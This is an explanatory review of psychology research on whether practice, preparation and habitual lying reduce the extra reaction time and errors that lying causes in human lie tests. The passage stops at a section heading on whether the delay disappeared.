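# How practice, preparation and habit change the cognitive cost of lying

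## Why lying takes longer than telling the truth, and how the difference is measured

The cognitive cost of lying is the extra time people take, and the extra mistakes they make, when they answer a question falsely instead of truthfully. Psychologists have tried to measure it for more than a century, at first hoping to catch criminals. Around 1930, the Russian researcher Alexander Luria timed how quickly crime suspects produced word associations and found that guilty suspects were slower and more erratic when the words related to the crime. Others who tried such methods found no reliable difference. According to *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017), interest in reaction times then lapsed from about 1940 to 1990. It returned when computers made accurate timing easy and researchers developed new tasks that compare lies and truths from the same person.

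In those tasks people are reliably slower when they lie. Researchers disagree about whether practice can change that. Many liars outside the laboratory have had practice. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) point to suspects who have rehearsed their story before an interrogation, and to people who have told the same lie so often that they believe it. If practice removes the delay, a lie test based on reaction times will fail against these people in particular.

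### Where the extra time goes

When people are asked their name, the real one comes to mind at once, whether or not they intend to give it. Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama (2023) use this example in *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*. The tendency for the true answer to come to mind first is called the truth default, and it means that a liar has to set that answer aside. Verschuere and Shalvi (2014), in *The Truth Comes Naturally! Does It?*, describe physical evidence for it from an experiment in which people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii controller. When they lied, their arms veered towards the true answer on the way to the false one. Recordings of muscle activity show the same early pull towards the truth, even in lies that people went on to tell correctly.

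The true answer may be a step in producing a lie as well as an obstacle to it. Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere (2014) tested this in *Lying relies on the truth*. Their 26 participants answered questions such as "Are you a student?", truthfully or falsely on cue, while the word YES or NO stood above and below the key word of the question. On lies, errors rose from 11.2% when the flanking words gave the true answer to 15.6% when they gave the false one, and correct lies came 22 ms later. So a flanking NO hindered a student who had to lie, even though NO was the correct response. This makes sense if the student first works out the true answer (yes), which a flanking NO disturbs, and then reverses it, so that lying takes one more step than telling the truth.

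In a second experiment, the flanking words had more influence when they gave the true answer on three out of four trials than when they did so on one in four, as expected if people were using them. But the evidence has a gap, because lies in the first experiment were quickest when the flankers were meaningless hash signs, so true flankers did not speed up lying in absolute terms. Debey and colleagues reply that hash signs make a poor baseline because nobody has to read them.

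Researchers agree less about how a liar holds back the true answer. Muñoz García and colleagues describe one study in which people who were better at inhibiting responses were also better at lying, and another that found no such relation using the stop-signal task, which measures how fast a person can cancel a response. The true answer seems to compete with the lie, but it is not clear that liars overcome this competition by actively suppressing the true answer.

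Choosing a lie also takes time. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) had people say the colour of a square aloud or claim that it was a different colour. The difference in response time between lies and truths was larger when participants had two or three false colours to choose from than when they had only one. In ordinary life, the lie must also be plausible and fit what the liar has already said. Most practice experiments use yes-no questions, which have only one false answer and require no invention, so their results bear mainly on suppressing the true answer and reversing it.

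Participants in the reaction-time tasks also don't decide whether to lie, because the experimenter tells them when to do it. This matters for the truth default, which may not hold when lying pays. In one experiment that Verschuere and Shalvi review, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Those who had to report quickly gave higher numbers than those who could take their time, which suggests a fast impulse to lie. Verschuere and Shalvi hypothesize that the truth comes first unless a lie brings some important profit. Suchotzki and colleagues instead reconcile the findings by separating the choice to lie, which the die experiments concern, from the work of producing the lie afterwards, which the reaction-time tasks concern. If so, someone could choose to lie quickly and still be slow to give the false answer.

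### The two tasks

In the Sheffield lie test, which Spence and colleagues introduced in 2001, people lie or tell the truth according to a colour. In the version that Van Bockstaele and colleagues used, participants first answered a list of questions honestly, so that the experimenters knew the truth. Then a question such as "Did you drink water?" appeared on a screen with the labels YES and NO. Participants had to answer truthfully if the labels were blue and falsely if they were yellow (for some participants, the colours were reversed). Someone who had drunk water that day would press the yes key under blue labels and the no key under yellow ones. Each question appeared in both colours over a block, so the experimenters could compare lies and truths on the same question. Because lies and truths come in random order, people also take longer when they change from one to the other, which psychologists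 call a switch cost.

The differentiation-of-deception task keeps lies and truths in separate blocks. Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, flashed a name, a date or a town on the screen for 300 ms, and participants pressed one key for "self" and another for "other". Half of the items were the participant's own name, birth date and home town, and the other half had no personal meaning. In the truthful block people pressed "self" for their own name. In the deceptive block they pretended to be someone else, and pressed "other" for their own name and "self" for the unfamiliar one. (Suchotzki and colleagues use the label differently, for tasks in which people lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another.)

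In a block that consists entirely of lies, participants can give the required responses with hardly any lying. They can decide that the "self" key means "other" and then answer every item honestly under the new meanings. Experimenters add catch trials to prevent this. Occasionally the word SELF or OTHER itself appears, and the participant must press the key with that meaning, in the deceptive block as well as in the truthful one. Anyone who has mentally swapped the keys is likely to hesitate or get it wrong. Hu and colleagues mixed 30 catch trials into each block of 120. In the Sheffield lie test, the words "yes" and "no" serve as catch trials, and participants have to take them literally whatever the colour of the labels. Scheuble and Beauducel (2020), in *Cognitive processes during deception about attitudes revisited*, excluded one participant because her reaction times on catch trials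 suggested that she had reversed the buttons.

### The lie effect

The lie effect is the average reaction time on lies minus the average reaction time on truthful answers. If a participant takes an average of 1,080 ms to answer truthfully and 1,260 ms to lie, the lie effect is 180 ms. Researchers also calculate a lie effect for errors. If the participant gets 8% of truthful answers and 13% of lies wrong, that effect is 5 percentage points. Researchers usually calculate reaction times from correct answers only, and they look at both effects because people can answer faster by being less careful.

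In a meta-analysis of 114 computerised studies with 3,307 participants, Suchotzki and colleagues found that lying took an average of 115 ms longer than telling the truth, and 180 ms longer in the Sheffield lie test alone. When the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the standardised difference was still large (d = 1.05, meaning that the average gap is about as big as its spread from person to person). These are laboratory figures, and two earlier meta-analyses of lies in interviews, where researchers often used stopwatches and timed only a few answers, found almost no delay. A difference of a tenth of a second is hard to detect unless a computer does the timing, people answer at once, and the averages cover about 20 or more answers of each kind.

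The lie effect is the difference between two average times, so it can shrink without any improvement in lying. In an example with invented numbers, three people start with identical times and then practise.

| | Truthful answers | Lies | Lie effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three before practice | 1,000 ms | 1,180 ms | 180 ms |
| Anna after practice | 1,000 ms | 1,080 ms | 80 ms |
| Ben after practice | 1,100 ms | 1,180 ms | 80 ms |
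| Carla after practice | 850 ms | 1,030 ms | 180 ms |

Anna has become faster at lying. Ben lies at the same speed as before, but his truthful answers have become slower, and his lie effect (the extra time he takes to lie rather than tell the truth) is the same as Anna's. Carla has become faster at the whole task, perhaps because she now finds the keys without thinking. Her lies are 150 ms faster than before, a larger improvement than Anna's, but her lie effect has not changed.

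Ben's pattern also appears in experiments. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), a meta-analysis of experiments that gave people extra mental work during a lie test, found that the gap between lies and truths shrank because the truthful answers slowed down (g = −0.18, a small change). People can also slow their truthful answers on purpose. Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 17 studies in which participants had learned how the test worked or how to beat it, in some cases by delaying their truthful answers, and found an average lie effect close to zero (d = 0.13).

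Hu and colleagues found a pattern similar to Carla's. Their 48 participants did the task twice, and the average response time fell from 577 ms to 540 ms. In the control group, which simply repeated the task after a break, the lie effect did not change significantly.

Practice can reduce the lie effect by speeding up all answers. If it cuts every response time by a fifth, average times of 1,000 ms for truths and 1,180 ms for lies become 800 and 944 ms. The lie effect falls from 180 to 144 ms, although lies still take 18% longer than truths. A smaller lie effect after practice is therefore hard to interpret without the two average times and a control group that spent as long on the task but did not lie more than usual.

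### What it means for lying to get easier

Reaction times and errors measure whether lying becomes easier in the sense of being faster and more accurate compared with telling the truth. Lying might also become easier by taking up less of a person's attention, or by bringing less guilt and nervousness, and these changes need not happen together.

A faster lie can even take more effort than a slower one. Suchotzki and colleagues found a smaller lie effect in studies that urged participants to lie as convincingly as possible. They suggest that motivated liars may put more effort into controlling their answers, but add that these participants may instead have slowed their truthful answers to fake a good result. If a lie is as fast as the truth because the liar is trying hard, it is not automatic, since an automatic skill is both fast and takes little effort.

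Effort is also difficult to measure. People's reports of it do not always match recordings of their brain activity. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel, 2026) cites studies in which people who score high on Machiavellianism, a manipulative and cynical disposition, say that lying takes them less effort and makes them feel less guilty. Scheuble and Beauducel looked for a similar difference in the brain activity of 99 people who lied about their attitudes. Lies weakened the late positive component, a brain wave that shrinks when another task draws attention away, but the researchers found no sign that this effect depended on how Machiavellian the person was.

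The unpleasantness of lying may make it slower. Suchotzki and colleagues describe experiments by Furedy and colleagues in which lies and truths differed in bodily arousal, even when the questions were neutral. Extra mental load did not seem to alter that difference, which suggests that arousal is not just a by-product of effort. People name the ink colour of emotional words more slowly than that of neutral ones, and arousal could delay a lie in the same way. Someone who no longer minds telling a particular lie might therefore tell it faster without becoming a more skilled liar.

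## Experiments in which repetition left most of the cost in place

If practice makes lying easier, the lie effect should shrink when people repeat a lying task. Two research groups tested this in experiments published in 2005, and both concluded that lying still takes extra mental effort after practice. A German team reached the same conclusion in 2026 after recording the brain activity of 114 people, although its participants became faster and more accurate at lying, even relative to telling the truth.

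### Lies about memorised words

In *Differential effects of practice on the executive processes*, Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu (2005) had people memorise a list of words. A week later the participants saw these words mixed with new ones and pressed a key to say whether each was old or new. In one condition they answered truthfully throughout, and in another they lied throughout, calling old words new and new words old. In a third they decided on each trial whether to lie, having been told to do so about half the time. They completed two blocks of 145 trials in each condition, so the researchers could compare the second block with the first.

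Practice made people faster in all three conditions. Lies sped up a little less than truthful answers, so the gap between them grew slightly. This resembles Carla's pattern in the invented example.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Averaging over many trials reduces the noise and leaves the voltage changes that regularly accompany an answer. One of these is the medial frontal negativity, a dip in voltage over the front and middle of the head just after the key press. Researchers take a deeper dip as a sign that two responses conflict and that the person is monitoring which one to give. With practice, the dip became shallower for truthful answers but did not change in either lying condition. The late positive component, which Johnson and colleagues call the P300, grew with practice when people told the truth. It grew only slightly when they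 lied throughout, and not at all when they chose when to lie.

Johnson and colleagues concluded from this that practice had reduced the mental control people needed to tell the truth, but not the control they needed to lie. They wrote that the extra difficulty of lying was unlikely to disappear entirely "even after thousands of trials of practice". Their participants had done only 290 trials in each condition, so this was a long extrapolation. The prediction was also cautious, because it would still be correct if practice removed nine tenths of the extra difficulty.

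Johnson and colleagues compared lying with conflicts in perception, which earlier researchers had found to resist practice. The best-known example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as BLUE printed in green. Stroop himself gave people 200 such words a day for eight days, and the delay caused by the conflict fell from about 418 ms per word to about 82 ms (MacLeod, 1998). MacLeod thinks the design exaggerated this drop, but other studies have also found that the delay shrinks with practice but does not disappear. If lying is like the Stroop task, long practice might make it much easier, though still harder than telling the truth. Two blocks are too few to show whether that would happen.

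### Three sessions of statements about oneself

In *Practice Effects, Workload, and Reaction Time*, Vendemia, Buzan and Green (2005) spread the practice over three sessions. Participants judged true and false statements about themselves, and the colour of each statement signalled whether to answer truthfully or lie. They lied on half of the trials. Lies took longer than truthful answers, and the difference stayed constant across sessions.

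The researchers used this result to support a cognitive account of deception, in which lying is slow because it demands attention and memory. Psychophysiologists have emphasized arousal and emotion more. A delay due to nerves might well have faded by the third session, so a constant delay fits the cognitive account somewhat better, but this evidence is far from conclusive.

Van Bockstaele and colleagues note, however, that the difference in errors between lies and truthful answers became smaller over the sessions, which they take as a sign that practice may have had some effect. This change is hard to explain as a trade of speed for accuracy, since lies did not become slower relative to truthful answers. But it could also mean that people had grown careless with their truthful answers, so it doesn't prove that they were lying better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the delay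 persisted than that the whole cost did.

The form of the task may have made the delay harder to reduce. *Brain Imaging Research* (Vendemia, 2009), an annual report to the US Army, describes this laboratory's main procedure. A statement appears, followed by a second screen with the word "True" or "False", and the participant presses a key to agree or disagree with that word. A student lying about the statement "I am a student" must disagree if the next word is "True" and agree if it is "False". The same lie therefore requires different keys on different trials, so people cannot speed up by learning which key goes with which statement. The three-session study also examined "response congruity", which suggests that it used this procedure or a similar one.

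### Lies about personal plans

Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues asked people to lie about their own plans, such as getting married, taking a sabbatical or learning an instrument. About three days before the experiment, participants rated 168 possible plans from "absolutely unwanted" to "absolutely wanted". For each person, the researchers picked 17 to 20 of the most wanted plans and as many of the most unwanted. They explained the task with two practice items, one that everyone planned to do ("completing questionnaires") and one that nobody did ("kissing a fish").

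The plans then appeared one at a time, and participants pressed one key for "wanted" and another for "unwanted". They told the truth in one block and lied in another, then repeated both blocks. Half of the participants lied first. Each plan appeared twice in every block, so a participant told between 68 and 80 lies in the first round and the same number in the second. Each block also contained 16 catch trials. The researchers excluded three people who had probably swapped the meanings of the keys and three who had too few usable trials.

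That is a small amount of practice. The researchers repeated the blocks mainly to get more trials for averaging the brain signals, not to train the participants, and they wanted to check that the repetition did not change the effects they were measuring.

They measured three components of the brain's response. The first was the medial frontal negativity, the supposed sign of conflict between responses, from 10 to 80 ms after the key press. The second was the late positive component, measured further back on the head from 100 ms before the press to 100 ms after it. A smaller wave here indicated a heavier mental workload. The third was the pre-response positivity, a peak over the front and middle of the head in the last 100 ms before the press. Researchers think it shrinks during strategic monitoring, when people have to keep a longer-term goal in mind and check their answers against it. Someone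 who pretends not to want children, for instance, has to remember both the real plan and the aim of hiding it.

All three components differed between lies and truthful answers in the expected direction, and they also changed when participants repeated the task. In the table below, the figures for the two rounds are averages over lies and truthful answers combined.

| Average voltage (microvolts) | Truthful answers | Lies | First round | Second round |
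|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal negativity | 1.63 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 1.57 |
| Pre-response positivity | 3.23 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 2.83 |
| Late positive component | 6.72 | 4.30 | 4.20 | 6.83 |

The difference between lies and truthful answers did not shrink significantly from the first round to the second for any of the three components (in statistical terms, there was no significant interaction). (The paper gives an F value of 20.31 for the pre-response positivity, which would be highly significant, but this is evidently a misprint, because the p value beside it is .45 and the effect size is .01.) The researchers concluded that lying about one's plans does not seem to become cognitively easier with practice.

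The reaction times and errors don't fit this conclusion well.

| | Truthful answers | Lies | Lie effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, first round | 849 ms | 1,166 ms | 317 ms |
| Reaction time, second round | 803 ms | 1,041 ms | 238 ms |
| Errors, first round | 3.9% | 9.4% | 5.6 points |
| Errors, second round | 4.1% | 8.0% | 3.9 points |

The lie effect fell by a quarter in reaction times (interaction p < .001) and by almost a third in errors (interaction p < .01). Truthful answers became about 5% faster, so the change did not come from slower truthful answers, unlike Ben's in the invented example. Lies sped up proportionally more, by about 11%, and went from taking 37% longer than truthful answers in the first round to 30% longer in the second. People also made fewer mistakes when they lied, so they did not lie faster by being less careful.

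Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues describe the interaction in the reaction times in an unusual way, writing that the difference between lies and truthful answers was greater in the second round "in relation to *SE*", the standard error, which expresses how uncertain an average is. The difference itself fell from 317 to 238 ms. The researchers base their description on the F values, which rose from 101 to 154. F here is the average difference divided by its standard error, then squared, so the published figures imply that the standard error fell from about 32 ms to about 19 ms. The participants had become more alike in how much lying slowed them down, so they could be more certain that a difference existed, even though it was smaller.

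The extra time people took to lie decreased, but a smaller delay can be easier to detect if it is also more uniform. That would help a lie test, but it doesn't show whether lying became harder or easier for the people doing it.

### What the brain measures can show

The conclusion that lying did not get easier therefore rests on the brain measures, which support only the narrower conclusion that lying did not get easier by more than telling the truth did. The first table shows that all three components moved in the direction of truthful answers from the first round to the second. For the medial frontal negativity and the late positive component, the shift was about as large as the difference between lying and telling the truth. If the researchers interpret the components correctly, lying did get easier, because participants had less conflict and a lighter workload in the second round and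 there was no sign that lies benefited less than truthful answers.

This also differs from the result of Johnson and colleagues, who found a clear benefit only for truthful answers. Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that truthful answers about words learned a week earlier had more room to improve than truthful answers about plans people had held for a long time. That is plausible for the memory part of the task. But we would then expect the brain's response to truthful answers to hardly change with repetition, and the table shows no sign of that.

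It is less clear why the lie effect shrank in behaviour but not in the brain. The timing of the measurements may explain it. The researchers measured all three components within about a tenth of a second of the key press, whereas a lie took more than a second to produce. If practice helped people work out the true answer and reverse it more quickly, much of the change would have happened earlier, and these measurements could have missed it. Participants also told the same lie about each plan four times, always with the same key, so they may have begun to learn which key went with which plan. A non-significant interaction also does not prove that nothing changed. The researchers had calculated that 47 people would be enough to detect the basic difference between lies and truthful answers, but a change in that difference is usually smaller and harder to detect.

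The brain measures and the behaviour also gave conflicting results about which lies were harder, as they did about the effect of repetition. This is a reason not to treat the brain measures as the better guide to difficulty. In all three components, the difference between lies and truthful answers was larger for wanted plans than for unwanted ones. The researchers infer that it is harder to deny something one wants, perhaps because it feels like denying part of oneself. But people made more mistakes when they lied about unwanted plans, where the error gap between lies and truthful answers was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for wanted plans. The brain measures and the behaviour probably reflect different parts of the work of lying.

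Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues also support their conclusion by comparing people. Those who score high on Machiavellianism tend to lie more often, so they should show a smaller cost if frequent lying makes lying easier. The researchers measured the trait with two questionnaires and a combined score, and found that it was not significantly related to the lie effect in reaction times or errors, or to the medial frontal negativity or late positive component. There was a weak hint that lying changed the pre-response positivity less in people with high scores, but it appeared on only some of the scales and mostly fell short of significance.

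This fits the earlier experiment on lies about attitudes, but it is only indirect evidence about practice. A questionnaire about manipulative tactics and cynicism does not measure how many lies a person has told, and someone may lie often at work but never have lied about wanting children. Most participants also scored in the middle of the range and had nothing to gain by lying well. The researchers say that a relation might appear in people with more extreme scores, or when there is a reward for success.

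### The objection about equal mixing

In all three experiments, people practised telling the truth about as much as they practised lying. Van Bockstaele and colleagues object to both of the 2005 studies for this reason, arguing that the truthful practice may have counteracted the practice in lying. Both kinds of answer may improve together, which leaves the lie effect unchanged, or repeated truthful answers may strengthen the truth default and so undo some of the gains from practising lies. A suspect who rehearses a false alibi does not usually rehearse the true story equally often, so an experiment with equal practice could underestimate the effect of rehearsal.

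The objection applies most clearly to the three-session study, where people alternated between lies and truthful answers within each session, in equal numbers. Van Bockstaele and colleagues had a control group that practised in the same way. Over 900 trials, its lie effect on one set of questions hardly changed, measuring 148 ms at the start, 145 ms during the long middle phase and 171 ms at the end. In the middle phase, the lie effects of groups that lied more often or less often diverged from the control group's. This suggests that an equal mix holds the lie effect steady. But the control group also answered a second set of questions under the same conditions, and for these the lie effect fell from 226 to 131 ms. The group had only about 14 people, so its averages could have shifted a good deal by chance.

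It is harder to say how far the objection applies to Johnson and colleagues. In one condition, their participants lied in long, unbroken runs, which should have given practice a better chance to work. But they also gave blocks of truthful answers between these runs, and roughly half of their answers over the whole experiment were lies. Equal practice at lying and telling the truth cannot by itself explain why the brain's response changed only for truthful answers, because simple improvement at both would have changed both responses. To explain the difference, one has to assume that the truthful blocks made lying harder. The experiment cannot test this assumption because it had no group that practised only lies.

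In the 2026 experiment, participants told as many truths as lies and their lie effect still fell by a quarter, so equal practice doesn't always hide an improvement. Equal practice might still explain why the brain measures showed no such change, and the behavioural improvement might have been larger if participants had practised only lies. In an experiment done after Johnson's, a group that practised only lies brought its lie effect close to zero.

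In *The Ease of Lying*, Verschuere, Spruyt and colleagues quote and dispute the prediction about thousands of trials. They changed the mix of lies and truths by adding only 72 trials, all lies for some participants and all truthful for others, and this was enough to change how difficult lying was.

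## What happens when most answers are lies

Some people lie so habitually that lying may be as easy for them as telling the truth. Verschuere and colleagues imitated this on a small scale by changing how often people lied during a Sheffield lie test. They randomly assigned 63 undergraduates to three groups and asked them about everyday activities, such as whether they had bought a newspaper.

Everyone answered 36 test questions twice, once truthfully and once with a lie. The researchers varied the overall proportion of lies by adding 36 filler questions, also shown twice. The frequent-lie group lied in response to every filler question, the frequent-truth group answered them all truthfully, and the control group lied half of the time. Excluding the 36 catch trials, the frequent-lie group therefore lied on 75% of questions, the control group on 50% and the frequent-truth group on 25%.

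The researchers calculated the lie effect from the test questions only. All three groups lied on these questions as often as they told the truth, so any difference between the groups had to come from the mix of lies and truths on the surrounding questions, not from rehearsing particular answers.

The table gives each group's lie effect as an effect size (d), the average gap relative to its spread from person to person.

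| Group | People | Share of lies | Lie effect in reaction times | Lie effect in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-truth | 21 | 25% | 2.57 | 1.65 |
| Control | 20 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Frequent-lie | 22 | 75% | 0.36 (not significant) | −0.32 (not significant) |

The size of the lie effect differed between groups in both reaction times and errors (p < .001). In reaction times, however, only the frequent-truth group differed significantly from the control group (p < .01). The frequent-lie group had a smaller lie effect than the control group, but not significantly so (p = .12).

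The effect sizes make the result look more lopsided than it was, because an effect size also grows when delays vary less from person to person, and they varied less in the frequent-truth group than in the control group. The published test statistics imply that the delay in milliseconds was about twice the control group's in the frequent-truth group and about two-fifths of the control group's in the frequent-lie group, so telling the truth often still changed the delay more than lying often did.

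The paper reports a highly significant difference in errors between the frequent-lie group and the control group (t = 6.33), but this is probably a slip. The test has 41 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sizes of the two groups. Comparing the frequent-lie group with the frequent-truth group would give 41, while comparing it with the control group would give 40. The other published figures suggest a t value of about 2 for the control comparison, which is borderline significant.

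### Whether frequent lying removes the truth default

Verschuere and colleagues conclude that habitual lying moves the lie towards becoming the dominant response. If the lie had become the first answer to come to mind, people should have taken longer to tell the truth than to lie, but no group did. The frequent-lie group made slightly more mistakes on truthful answers than on lies, but this reversal was not significant (p = .09). The lack of a significant delay for lies in a group of 22 people also does not mean that the delay had gone.

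The gap between lie and truth times probably narrowed partly because truthful answers were slower. Over lies and truths together, the frequent-lie group tended to be slower than the control group (p = .08). If the average of two times rises while the gap between them narrows, the shorter time, here the one for truthful answers, must have risen.

The comparison with the control group is also shaky because that group's own results varied. It answered the filler and test questions under the same conditions, with equal numbers of lies and truths, yet its lie effect in reaction times was 1.30 on the filler questions and 0.77 on the test questions. That difference is larger than the one between the control group and the frequent-lie group.

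Later experiments make it more likely that frequent lying reduces the lie effect. Van Bockstaele and colleagues repeated the manipulation in 2012 with 42 students and three times as many filler trials. While the groups were lying at different rates, the lie effect on the test questions was 53 ms in the frequent-lie group, 145 ms in the control group and 239 ms in the frequent-truth group. The lie effect on errors was 0.6, 2.3 and 5.3 percentage points, in the same order. This time, frequent lying lowered the delay by about as much as frequent truth-telling raised it. A steady trend across the three groups was significant, but the researchers did not separately test the difference between the frequent-lie and control groups.

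Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *When deception becomes easy*, named this pattern the truth proportion effect. In one of their experiments, when participants had no advance hint about whether to lie, the lie effect was 16 ms in the frequent-lie group and 197 ms in the control group, a significant difference. Lies were about 100 ms faster in the frequent-lie group than in the control group, and truthful answers were about 80 ms slower. So frequent lying seems to speed up lies and slow down truthful answers, and a lie effect near zero reflects both changes. The researchers found no evidence that lying can become easier than telling the truth.

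Suchotzki and colleagues found that truthful answers were not significantly slower than lies in any of the 114 studies in their meta-analysis. However, they could identify only two studies in which people lied more often than they told the truth, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about frequent liars.

All the figures above were also measured while people were mostly lying. As Van Bockstaele and colleagues pointed out in 2012, such figures show only that lying is easier *while* people are lying often. Someone who has just told four lies in a row may expect to lie again, and will then be ready for another lie but not for a request for the truth. That readiness could vanish as soon as the mix changes. To find a lasting change in the truth default, researchers have to return to equal numbers of lies and truths and measure the lie effect again, which the 2011 experiment did not do.

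### Adding truthful questions to a lie test

A temporary effect can still be useful in a lie test, because the examiner controls the mix of questions. Verschuere and colleagues proposed adding many questions that the suspect will answer truthfully, to make the occasional lie harder. If delays follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.77 means that about 78% of people are slower when they lie, and an effect size of 2.57 means that more than 99% are.

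The examiner has to know the true answers to the added questions. Verschuere and colleagues suggest using facts that the suspect does not dispute and the police can check. For example, if a suspect admits to being in Central Park at around 10 p.m., the examiner could surround the statement "I physically assaulted Mr. X" with statements about that evening. If the added statements do not have to concern the crime, the examiner could use anything obviously true, such as "I'm in front of a computer".

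Suchotzki and colleagues compared studies and found the opposite of what this proposal predicts. The average effect was smaller in studies with mostly truthful answers (d = 1.18) than in studies with an equal mix (d = 1.44). But studies with more truthful answers were also more likely to include instructions to lie convincingly, which were associated with smaller effects, and they tended to use different kinds of test. The experiments that randomly assigned people to groups are better evidence on this point, and they support the proposal.

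The method is harder to use in a police station than in a laboratory. Suchotzki and colleagues note that examiners cannot expect suspects to lie and tell the truth on command, as the Sheffield lie test requires. Guilty and innocent suspects will both deny an assault. The examiner would then have to compare the denial with answers to other questions, which may differ from it for reasons unrelated to lying.

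In the Central Park example, the suspect agrees with most of the statements and rejects only the accusation. A rare "no" among many "yes" answers could be slow even if it is true. Suchotzki and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in a 2005 brain-imaging study. Only one trial in ten required a "yes", which was always truthful, while lies required the common response "no". Truthful answers were so much slower than lies (d = −6.91) that Suchotzki and colleagues excluded the study from their meta-analysis. Examiners could reduce the problem by including undisputed statements that the suspect will truthfully reject, but they would still need to try the test on innocent people to see how many it misclassifies as guilty.

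### People who lie often in daily life

If months or years of lying have a lasting effect, frequent liars should show a smaller lie effect even in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths. In August 2012, 1,005 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam took part in a study by Debey, De Schryver and colleagues (2015), *From junior to senior Pinocchio*. They heard simple questions through headphones, such as "Can pigs fly?", and lied on half of 120 trials. They also reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, colleagues, acquaintances and strangers. (The researchers excluded a 12-year-old boy who claimed 315.)

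| Age | Lies in past 24 hours, average | Lies, median | Lie effect in reaction times | Lie effect in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | 1.8 | 0 | 135 ms | 5.2 points |
| 9–12 | 2.6 | 1 | 133 ms | 5.3 points |
| 13–17 | 2.8 | 2 | 138 ms | 3.8 points |
| 18–29 | 1.9 | 1 | 146 ms | 2.6 points |
| 30–44 | 2.1 | 1 | 278 ms | 4.1 points |
| 45–59 | 1.8 | 0 | 307 ms | 4.6 points |
| 60–77 | 1.6 | 0 | 332 ms | 6.0 points |

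Teenagers reported the most lies, and young adults had the smallest lie effect in errors. This loosely fits the idea that frequent liars are better at lying. But people aged 30 to 44 reported about as many lies as those aged 18 to 29, yet lying delayed them almost twice as much. The youngest children had the same delay as teenagers, although nearly two-thirds of the children reported no lies. Their delays were inconsistent, though, and the researchers suspect they were distracted by the rest of the museum.

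Debey and colleagues also found that individuals who reported more lies were slightly faster at lying, after allowing for how fast they told the truth (ρ = −.10). This correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The number of lies people reported was not related to their mistakes (ρ = −.03).

Even a strong correlation would not show that practice makes lying easier. People who find lying easy may lie more because they get away with it. Age could also produce the connection, since older adults reported fewer lies and took longer to lie. Debey and colleagues report no adjustment for age in this analysis. They also tested each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's lie effect shrank after a period of frequent lying.

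One day's lies are also a poor measure of how much practice someone has had. Almost half of the participants reported none, while about 9% told half of all the lies. The reports may be fairly honest. *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty* (University of Amsterdam, 2013) describes a dice experiment in which people who admitted to more frequent lying also claimed implausibly high winnings.

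People's opinions of their own lying skill are less useful here. In the 2019 survey *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, people who considered themselves good liars reported telling more lies per day. Debey and colleagues found the same among the museum visitors, but self-rated skill correlated only weakly with speed in the test. Frequent liars may simply be more confident, or less bothered by lying. Those at the museum also reported less unpleasant feelings when they lied.

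*Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature* (Verschuere and in 't Hout, 2016) reports a stronger correlation in 50 violent offenders in Dutch forensic institutions. The offenders had to lie on 40 trials, had to tell the truth on 40, and could choose on another 40. They lost money for slow or wrong answers, which made lying risky, and on average they lied on only 22% of the trials where they could choose. Those who chose to lie more often had a smaller lie effect on the other 80 trials (r = −.38 for reaction times).

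This correlation could be the truth proportion effect again. An offender who never chose to lie still lied on a third of all trials, while the one who chose to lie most often (83% of the time) lied on about 61%. The higher proportion of lies during the session could therefore have made lying easier for the frequent liars, regardless of how much they had lied in the past. Verschuere and in 't Hout also consider the reverse possibility, that people who find lying easier are more inclined to do it.

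The offenders' personality scores provide little evidence that long practice makes lying easier. Those who scored high on grandiose and manipulative traits, such as using charm to con people, chose to lie roughly three times as often as those who scored low. But these traits were not significantly related to the lie effect in either reaction times or errors.

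## Training people to deny their own identity

Timing people before and after they practise particular lies is a more direct way to study practice than comparing frequent liars with other people. Hu and colleagues did this with their identity task, in which 48 participants denied their own name, birth date and home town and claimed an unfamiliar name, date and town as theirs. Each participant first marked any names, dates or towns with personal associations, such as a town where relatives lived, and the researchers then picked unfamiliar ones.

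Denying their own details was much harder for participants than claiming unfamiliar ones, as the truth default would predict. Across all groups and both rounds of testing, people took 111 ms longer to call their own details "other" than "self", but only 40 ms longer to call the unfamiliar details "self" than "other". The lie effects reported below are averages of both kinds of lie, so they understate how much denying their own details slowed people. The researchers found no sign that training affected the two kinds differently.

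### The three groups

After the first round, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 16. The control group spent 15 minutes on an unrelated task, judging whether dots on a screen were moving, and then repeated the truthful and deceptive blocks.

The second group received an instruction but no practice. The researchers showed each participant their reaction times and errors from the first round and explained that slower, less accurate answers in the deceptive block revealed their lies. They then told participants to try their best to lie faster and with fewer mistakes in the second round.

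The training group received the same feedback and instruction, then completed three more deceptive blocks with short breaks between them. These blocks had 360 trials and took about 15 minutes. A quarter of the trials were catch trials, so the training contained 270 lies, or 45 for each of the six items. Participants had already told 15 lies about each item in the first round. Repeating so few lies so many times may train key presses as much as lying.

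| | Instruction only | Instruction and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lie effect, first round | 112 ms | 109 ms |
| Lie effect, second round | 63 ms | 16 ms |
| Reduction | 49 ms (44%) | 93 ms (85%) |
| Truthful answers, second round | 497 ms | 505 ms |
| Lies, second round | 560 ms | 521 ms |

The reduction was significant in both groups. In the second round, the people who had received only the instruction were still significantly slower when they lied (p < .001), but the people who had also practised were not (p > .1). In the control group, the lie effect did not change significantly.

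### Whether the delay disappeared

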